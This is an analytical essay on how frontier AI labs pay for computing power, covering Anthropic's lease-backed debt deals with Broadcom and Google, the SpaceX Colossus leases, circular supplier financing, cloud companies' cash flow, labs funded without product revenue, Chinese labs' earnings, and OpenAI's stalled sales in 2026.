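Anthropic kept some chips for research even though giving them to customers would have eased the limits. But Axios reports that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs, which means customers got more of the chips when demand was highest and researchers got more at other times. It is not known whether research got less in total than Anthropic had planned.

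Subscriptions may have made it easier for labs to limit customers' usage. A subscriber who hits a limit still pays the same monthly fee, so the lab loses revenue only if the subscriber leaves, whereas it loses revenue immediately when it refuses a customer who pays by the token.

Anthropic relieved the shortage by buying expensive short-term capacity, which made up about half of its third-quarter computing bill. Dylan Patel says that computing usually costs $10–15 million per megawatt, but that SpaceX could charge Anthropic and Google $25–40 million because it had built data centers without first finding a customer.

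### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Competition for customers can also affect how a lab uses its research compute. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but GPT-5's final training run probably used less than that of GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this partly to market pressure.

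A lab first trains a model to predict huge amounts of text (*pre-training*), then trains it further to be useful, for example by rewarding it for solving problems (*post-training*). Labs used to spend about a hundred times more on pre-training than on post-training. In 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training. In Epoch's example, a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance.

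The new methods let OpenAI make a better model with less compute. Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have required more experiments, data and time. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, which threatened its revenue, and because people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI improved a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

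This is an outside reconstruction based on uncertain training figures. It is also only weak evidence that products take compute away from research, because Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. If the reconstruction is right, market pressure made OpenAI choose a quicker project over a larger one. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch was unsure how much that mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to make a smaller one.

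### Do products take compute from research or pay for more?

Serving customers takes chips away from research immediately, but the revenue can buy more chips later. Which effect is larger depends on how much revenue a lab earns per dollar of compute spent on serving customers and on the price of additional chips.

In 2025, OpenAI earned about $1.50 for each dollar of computing power used to serve customers, and Anthropic earned about $1.70. If Dylan Patel's 40% figure is right for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, the company earned about $4.30 per dollar in that quarter. If a lab moved $10 million of computing capacity from research to customers and that capacity earned OpenAI's 2025 average, the lab could buy about $15 million of new research capacity with the revenue.

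| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | New research capacity at the old price | New research capacity at three times the price |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (OpenAI, 2025) | $15 million | $5 million |
| $4.30 (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | $43 million | $14 million |

Research gains if the new capacity, valued at the old price, is worth more than $10 million. At Anthropic's recent rate, products pay for more research than they displace even when chips cost three times as much. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, they do so only if extra chips cost less than one and a half times the old price. Both results are too favorable to products, because some revenue has to go to staff and marketing and the next customer may bring in less than the average one. Research also has less computing power until the new chips arrive, which can take many months in a shortage. If chip production reached its limit across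 the industry, a lab could gain capacity only by outbidding others.

Dylan Patel expects labs to give customers a shrinking share of their chips. In his view, the only reason to serve so many customers is "so you can grow your training fleet". He thinks the shift began in mid-2026, and his evidence is that Anthropic kept adding computing power while its revenue growth slowed, which suggests that more of the new chips went to research.

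The filing shows that revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, but Anthropic attributes this mainly to expensive short-term capacity. If that capacity cost about 50% more than a long-term contract, the difference would account for the whole fall. Any cut in model prices would also have reduced revenue per dollar of compute, even if Anthropic had not changed how it used its chips.

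Investors may resist such a shift. Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a lab with 20 gigawatts of computing power that could earn $100 billion from each gigawatt. Moving another tenth of its capacity to research would cost it $200 billion in revenue. Dylan Patel replied that the labs' executives and boards would still choose research, because they expect AGI to be far more profitable.

Monthly records of how many chips a lab used for research, compared with its earlier plans, would help settle whether sales to customers reduce research computing or pay for more of it. Early 2026 would be the best period to examine, because demand for Anthropic's models rose faster than the company had prepared for. If research computing fell below the plan and stayed there, customer use displaced it. If it dipped and then rose above the plan as new capacity arrived, sales probably paid for the increase, but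 confirming this would require knowing whether investors would have paid for the same chips without those sales.

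## How expected revenue attracts loans and investment

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. Its annualized revenue was then less than $9 billion, and it was losing money. According to an Epoch AI case study of the deals, lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to the program by August 2026. Anthropic could not have repaid that from its sales at the time of the announcement, so the lenders relied both on much larger future sales and on another party's promise to pay if those sales never came.

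### Borrowing against a lease

The largest piece of debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of computing systems built around TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money from investors and buys the machines. Anthropic has promised to lease them from AI XPV for five years, and its rent repays the investors.

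Bankers call such a company a special purpose vehicle. It holds the lease, the machines and the debt, so lenders know what they can claim if Anthropic stops paying. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as machines arrive, so the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize. Epoch expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

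The debt comes in three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom covers losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. The money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

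Suppose Anthropic stops paying when AI XPV owes $24 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders, and the machines sell for only $10 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders get all $10 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $14 billion. The B lenders get nothing. They would recover money only if the machines sold for more than $24 billion, which is unlikely for used chips just after a leading AI company has run out of money.

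### What the gap in interest rates measures

The B lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that difference, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders and would have accepted a lower rate for that alone.

The actual rates show only that Broadcom's promise lowered the A2 rate by at most 2.75 points. We can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of being repaid first, because nobody sold debt that had first claim on the machines but no promise from Broadcom. If the A2 lenders would have wanted, for example, 7% without the promise, being repaid first would account for 1.5 points of the 2.75-point gap and the promise for the other 1.25.

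This upper bound applies to the amounts that investors actually lent. They lent $4.5 billion through the class without Broadcom's support. If Anthropic had needed all $34.5 billion on those terms, the rate might have been well above 8.5%, or there might not have been enough willing lenders. Broadcom's promise would then have been worth far more to Anthropic than $660 million a year, because without it Anthropic would have had fewer chips.

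### Five data centers

Project companies at five sites have also borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf set up project companies that borrowed $3.2 billion. Fluidstack leases the buildings for an initial ten years and starts paying rent on each one when TeraWulf hands it over. The project companies use the rent to repay the lenders. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

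The Lake Mariner lenders still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, who have Broadcom's backing. One likely reason is that Google's support begins only when the lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings.

### Is money the limit?

Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast frontier labs add computing power. Its best evidence is the timing of the lending, much of which came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales jumped. The total was more than five times annualized revenue at the time of the announcement, so expected revenue mattered more to lenders than current revenue.

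It is less clear that the lenders trusted Anthropic. Only the $4.5 billion in class B, about 9% of the debt, came without a supplier's support. The other 91% reflects the lenders' confidence in Broadcom and Google at least as much as their confidence in Anthropic. Those two companies must have expected Anthropic to pay, or they would not have taken on the risk, but they also had other reasons to help. Both benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, and Google is a large investor in Anthropic.

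Anthropic is also only one company, and an unusually successful one, with annualized revenue that passed $47 billion by May 2026. A lab with slower growth might not have found suppliers willing to back it, and its failed attempts to borrow would leave a much smaller public record.

On October 26, 2026, four financial firms announced a second, larger deal, which provides $63 billion of financing for more Broadcom equipment. Another new company will buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom again protects the lenders who are first in line to be repaid. They are providing about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

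That leaves about $19.5 billion without Broadcom's support, compared with $4.5 billion in the first deal. Lenders seem to have become more willing to take a direct risk on Anthropic. However, the announcement names only Blackstone as committed to any of the unsupported part, and 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, puts Blackstone's share at $9 billion, so the rest may still need lenders.

The banks in the Anthropic deal almost withdrew, according to 董, citing the Wall Street Journal. Interest rates had risen, and some of the banks thought they were getting too little for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, kept them in the deal over the final weekend by agreeing to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. Many banks were still trying to sell AI loans they had made earlier. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data center project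 in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield. The banks in the Anthropic deal plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds as early as the first quarter of 2027, which will test whether ordinary bond investors want this debt.

Broadcom's own credit is another limit. Its promises on the two deals could reach about $72 billion, though they shrink as Anthropic pays rent. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time. Yet Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the first deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of systems through 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost as much as $690 billion. If Broadcom had to support 69% of that, its promises would total roughly $475 billion.

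Epoch's conclusion therefore looks right for 2026 but less certain for later years. Anthropic got the money both times, but the second deal was harder to close, and a few suppliers can't guarantee everyone's debts indefinitely.

### What "committed" means

Anthropic's leases are part of a much larger set of purchase and lease commitments, which came to $895.4 billion in early November 2026 and $900.9 billion a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. If computing costs stay at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic will need sales of about $200 billion a year to cover those payments,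 around three times its current pace.

Some of this money is much less certain than the word "commitment" suggests. About $213.8 billion, almost a quarter of the earlier total, is in arrangements that include a right to terminate or that cannot begin until certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX shows how much cancellation terms can matter. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Unless other terms apply, Anthropic can cancel for about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. Because SpaceX can cancel too, Anthropic cannot be sure of having that computing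 capacity in 2029.

The contracts with the big cloud companies are much firmer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. But Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity. If a data center opens a year late, the payments for it start late too, as does any research Anthropic planned to do there.

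The $900.9 billion total also excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under computing arrangements with no fixed price. The total is roughly what Anthropic will owe under its fixed-price contracts if everyone delivers and nobody cancels, so it is neither a debt nor a spending forecast.

In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, but it owes the three cloud companies more than 25 times as much. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap a little.

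Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. If it still plans that way, even its pessimistic forecast must show sales growing several-fold by 2030.

### Selling shares in future revenue

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a contract lets Google make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. This is rare written evidence that an investor's money may depend on what customers spend. However, the targets are redacted in the published contract, and if they are low, the condition may hardly matter. Amazon's funding also has milestones, but they depend on computing capacity.

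Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised much more. The company first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64.35 billion. It then sold 980 million at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

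At the offer price, the $81 billion bought a little over 5% of Anthropic, and with it the same share of future profits. The sum was almost two and a half times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI raised $1 billion in 2019, when it had nothing to sell. Some of the difference comes from enthusiasm for AI since then, but it is hard to believe that investors would have paid Anthropic's price without its sales record. Even so, $81 billion covers little more than one year of Anthropic's commitments.

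### The cloud companies are running short of cash

The companies that build most of the data centers have long paid for them with cash from their own businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software, but this is changing. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. Since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, capital spending has grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continue, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

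Oracle's capital spending already exceeded its operating cash flow when Epoch did its analysis, and Amazon's was reaching that point. On the same trends, Alphabet's spending would exceed its cash flow in early 2027, Meta's later that year, and Microsoft's in the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion of cash left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

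All five companies were still profitable because their accounts spread a data center's cost over many years. But a company that spends more cash than it brings in has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

Epoch stresses that it extended past trends and did not make a forecast. Analysts expect spending growth to slow sharply. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year through 2030. If operating cash flow matched spending in 2026 and kept growing 23% a year, it would fall about $150 billion short of spending in 2027 but cover it by 2029. However, analysts have greatly underestimated spending before. Their estimate for 2026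 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft base their plans partly on the labs' promises. They count the $276 billion Anthropic has promised to spend as future business, which makes it easier to justify building more. A forecast of what programmers and office workers will pay for Claude can therefore support a lease, which can support a loan to pay for a building.

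The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The Bank put the debts and other commitments of the largest cloud companies at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and said they could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

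The $4 trillion measures what the companies might have to pay, since it includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The US Federal Reserve reached a similar figure for a slightly different group that includes Broadcom and Nvidia. It found more than $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt, on top of debt that it expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskiest data center loans.

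Expected AI revenue can attract capital years before the sales arrive. If investors became more pessimistic about that revenue, labs, suppliers and cloud companies could all find it harder to raise money at the same time, even if sales had not yet fallen.

### Circular financing

Financing is *circular* when a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's own products. Suppose a chipmaker lends a lab $10 billion, and the lab uses it to buy chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. So far, though, it has only got its own money back, and it is $4 billion poorer in cash because it had to make the chips. Whether it ever earns the profit depends on how much of the loan the lab can repay from its own sales. (The table ignores interest and the resale value of the chips.)

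| Chipmaker's cash, $ billion | Strong demand for the lab's products | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lends to the lab | −10 | −10 |
| Sells chips to the lab | +10 | +10 |
| Makes the chips | −4 | −4 |
| Gets repaid | +10 | +3 |
| **Final result** | **+6** | **−1** |

The first three rows are the same in both cases, so investors can't judge demand from the chipmaker's early sales figures. A supplier may also lend when a bank won't, because the chipmaker breaks even if the lab repays $4 billion, while a bank that lent the same $10 billion would need all of it back. This advantage disappears if chips are so scarce that the chipmaker could have sold them to someone else for cash.

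Broadcom has lent to Anthropic in much this way, separately from the two big loan deals. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's *notes*, or IOUs, as payment for renting chips. Rijo reports that Broadcom hands over no cash under this agreement. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and left the debt unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

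The best case for seeing all this as ordinary supplier credit starts with how common such credit is. Car companies lend people money to buy cars, and those loans don't show a lack of demand. A new company with fast-growing sales and few assets is the kind of customer that needs credit, and its supplier is well placed to judge how much equipment it can use. In the two loan deals, most of the cash comes from outside lenders who can refuse, as some of the banks nearly did. Most importantly, Anthropic has real customers, who paid it far more in the third quarter of 2026 than the amount of its computing bill. Chips were also scarce that year, so Broadcom could probably have sold at least some of these to other buyers.

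The argument that circular financing hides weak demand rests on Broadcom's several roles. It sells the chips, accepts IOUs for the rent and guarantees other lenders against losses. Anthropic expects to pay more than $125 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to 董, and the $42 billion of notes equals about a third of that. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it could keep renting chips on credit for some time, and Broadcom would keep reporting healthy business. Investors could take those figures as a sign of strong demand and invest even more. The practice is spreading. 杨 reports in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms in August 2026 to mobilize more than $500 billion for AI, partly to help customers pay for its chips.

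The view that this is ordinary credit is much more convincing for Anthropic in 2026, because its customers already pay for all the computing it uses. The worry applies more to 2027 through 2030, when its computing bills will rise steeply and it can pay some of them with IOUs. Broadcom's sales will then be a poor guide to demand. Better indicators will be how much cash Anthropic collects from its customers and whether those customers are spending their own earnings or money from AI investors.

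## Comparing labs and periods with different revenue

If frontier scaling depended on selling AI products, a lab with few sales should have much less computing power than one with many, and a lab whose sales stopped growing should soon cut back. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading labs used in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Where most of its money came from | Computing power | 90% range |
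|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and AI products | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and other businesses | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Investors and AI products | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's advertising | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Investors | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI depended least on AI sales, yet they used just over half of the total. This is fairly good evidence that a company could reach the scale of late 2025 without relying on revenue from AI products. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when Anthropic's sales grew rapidly.

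### Google and Meta

Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but DeepMind had to share it with Google's cloud customers and the systems that recommend content. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of it. Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s and divided them between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and ads.

Advertising money lets a lab keep spending while its models lag. In May 2026, Epoch thought DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding agents. In early September, Google's only competitor to OpenAI's GPT-6 was still Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, and Gemini 4 Neon in November. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) reports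 that Neon is popular and is quietly taking market share. Money and chips evidently don't guarantee a leading model, though, since Meta also spent heavily and was still trying to catch up in May.

Neither company shows what would have happened without AI products, because Google sells Gemini to businesses and both companies had watched rivals find paying customers. Meta shifted heavily towards frontier AI only in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. Buying chips is also less risky for Meta than for a dedicated AI lab, because Meta can use them to rank Instagram posts if a new model disappoints.

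Advertising revenue is also becoming too small to cover all of the spending. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of the five big cloud companies, including Alphabet and Meta, at $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

### SpaceX becomes a landlord

xAI, SpaceX's AI unit, had many chips and few paying customers. In late 2025, its annualized revenue was below $1 billion, according to You and Bye, while Anthropic's was about $9 billion. Anthropic had at least nine times xAI's revenue but only about twice the computing power.

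In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the Colossus data centers in Memphis. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that by October the commitment had grown to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by some point in 2029. Either side can still exit with 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

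SpaceX had chips to spare partly because of its own mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the company had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers and had installed mismatched chips. According to 虎嗅's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), the mix of chips made it hard to train Grok models there, so SpaceX moved the work to Colossus 2. By mid-May, its pre-training team had fewer than five people, down from more than 20 a year earlier. Its models seem to have suffered. Engineers had trained its coding model on the output of Anthropic's Claude, and in December its coding product, Grok Build, began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

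Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic leased it, so Anthropic's customers didn't pay to build it. The lease moved the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s from SpaceXAI, which had few sales, to Anthropic, whose sales were growing fast. Those chips were about half of what SpaceXAI had used in December, and they added about a quarter to Anthropic's computing power. In the short run, product revenue helped determine which lab could scale, but it didn't increase the total computing power available to all labs.

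The longer-run effect is probably larger. A customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. That matches the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing that quarter. SpaceX is expanding Colossus 2, and renting out computing gives it cash and a reason to keep building.

Other tenants might have taken the chips if Anthropic hadn't. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers because frontier computing was scarce. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October, and the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026). Another customer, which SpaceX did not name, agreed to pay $1.11 billion a month from December (The News International, *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar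 AI customer*, 2026). Without Anthropic's sales, more of SpaceX's capacity might have gone to Google, which can pay for it from advertising.

### Raising money without sales

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest thing to a frontier lab without products. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence. It has no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). It still raised $1 billion within three months, and $7 billion by mid-2026, with only 33 people listing it as their employer on LinkedIn.

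In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest another $5 billion in SSI, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI had not released a model, so outsiders could not rank its work, but Globes reported in August that one might be close (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

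SSI's $12 billion in funding would last about nine weeks at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. A famous founder can apparently raise around $10 billion without sales, but nobody has yet raised $100 billion that way. Nvidia may have invested in SSI partly to win a customer, since it sells the chips SSI needs. SSI's investors had also already seen how much money ChatGPT could make, and they might have invested less if no AI product had ever sold well.

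DeepSeek got further with private money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which financed it from its founding in 2023. It became known for models that rivaled American ones while using less computing power. Its annualized revenue is about $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), though Epoch's estimate is about twice that. Epoch's comparison of computing power doesn't cover DeepSeek, but the company is thought to use more than 70% of its computing capacity for training.

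The hedge fund's money was apparently not enough for the next stage, and DeepSeek took outside investment in June 2026. An investor quoted in Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* said DeepSeek wanted to pay for better models and to offer staff shares, because competitors were going public. DeepSeek is now preparing for its own stock-market listing.

Investors don't seem to need much current revenue to value a lab highly. They value DeepSeek at about $74 billion, or 163 times its annualized revenue by Rhodium's calculation. The multiple is 50 for the Chinese lab Moonshot, 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. DeepSeek's investors are evidently paying for future sales, or for something other than sales. But the labs with large revenue have raised far more money.

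### Why Chinese labs earn less

In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026), Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI studied Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Together, the six earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the totals at $11 billion a year for the six and $105 billion for the two American labs. ByteDance earns about $4 billion of the $11 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion. Those figures mostly cover paid access to models and leave out much of what AI does for the companies' other businesses.

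Wu and Ho describe five sources of income: consumer apps, paid access to models, custom work for businesses and governments, license fees, and indirect gains through cloud computing and advertising. Consumer apps have huge audiences but earn little. According to 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. About 6% of those users paid, and the apps' gross margin was only 4.7%. A similar share of ChatGPT's users paid, about 5%, but its standard plan costs $20 a month, compared with $8 to $12 for the basic plans of some Chinese apps.

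Model access brings in less than it could because most of these companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on August 26, 2026. A day later, 12 other companies were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. By September 15, 26 were, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use rose 17%.

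DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. The rest goes to companies that sell access to the models but don't have to train the next one. If DeepSeek collected all of the spending, its income from model access would be roughly 12 times as large, though fewer people would probably use the models if DeepSeek were the only seller. Low revenue at a Chinese lab therefore doesn't necessarily mean low demand for its models.

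Moonshot is trying to collect a share of the revenue that other companies earn from its Kimi K3 model. The license requires companies that sell access to K3 to sign a commercial agreement once their annual revenue passes $20 million. Reuters reported that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earn from the model. The license may be hard to enforce because courts haven't settled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

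### Low revenue or too few chips?

Chinese labs also have trouble getting advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, so their smaller computing budgets don't by themselves show the effect of low revenue. Comparing Tencent and Alibaba helps separate the causes. Both have profitable older businesses, but Alibaba makes some of its own chips and has better access to data centers abroad. Tencent's capital spending trended down in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips, according to Rhodium Group, and more revenue would not have solved that problem.

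Chip supply in China improved in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 began to ease. Rhodium expects AI capital spending in China to grow 103% in 2026, to $139 billion, after 33% growth in 2025. We would expect such a jump if chip supply had been limiting spending. Tencent also paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI-related purchases in the second quarter, almost as much as its capital spending of 59 billion yuan. Such a large advance payment suggests that Tencent was probably short of supplies rather than money.

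China also invests more in AI per dollar of model revenue than the United States does. The six companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Chinese AI investment is about 17% of the roughly $800 billion that Rhodium estimates for American data centers. At the American ratio, China would spend about $84 billion instead of $139 billion. The comparison is rough because much of the capacity in both countries serves other cloud customers and older businesses.

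Money may soon limit Chinese AI investment more than the chip shortage does. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Rhodium concludes that financing is already a limit too, and that further growth probably depends on the stock market.

So far, investors have been willing to pay. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). They had raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. Sales rose too, and Z.ai's annualized revenue went from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. But the $27 billion was roughly six times the four labs' combined annualized revenue, so investors must have been counting on much more growth.

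Some of the money comes from established competitors that develop their own frontier models. Tencent has invested in all five Chinese labs that WireScreen (2026) examined, and Alibaba in three. State funds supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI and a larger share in chips and servers. Rhodium expects that even if the state effort grows, it will concentrate on chips.

The Chinese labs are closer to the leaders in model quality than in revenue. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, matches the scores the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Cybersecurity is only one skill, though. Labs that are behind can also learn from what has worked for the leaders, so a lab with little revenue may be able to stay six months behind only because better-funded labs keep moving ahead.

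### OpenAI's sales stall

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its annualized revenue was about $50 billion both in late September and at the end of November. That was almost 20% below plan, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so its poor reception, which news reports partly blamed for the stall, can't explain the first seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 more likely explains those weeks, since it came out 19 days after GPT-6 Astra and at one point took a third of all spending on OpenRouter. GPT-6.2 then failed to win customers back. In the week to December 3, GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of spending there, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra the same number of days after its release. OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, but its figures suggest that a lab's revenue can change quickly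 with the quality of its latest model.

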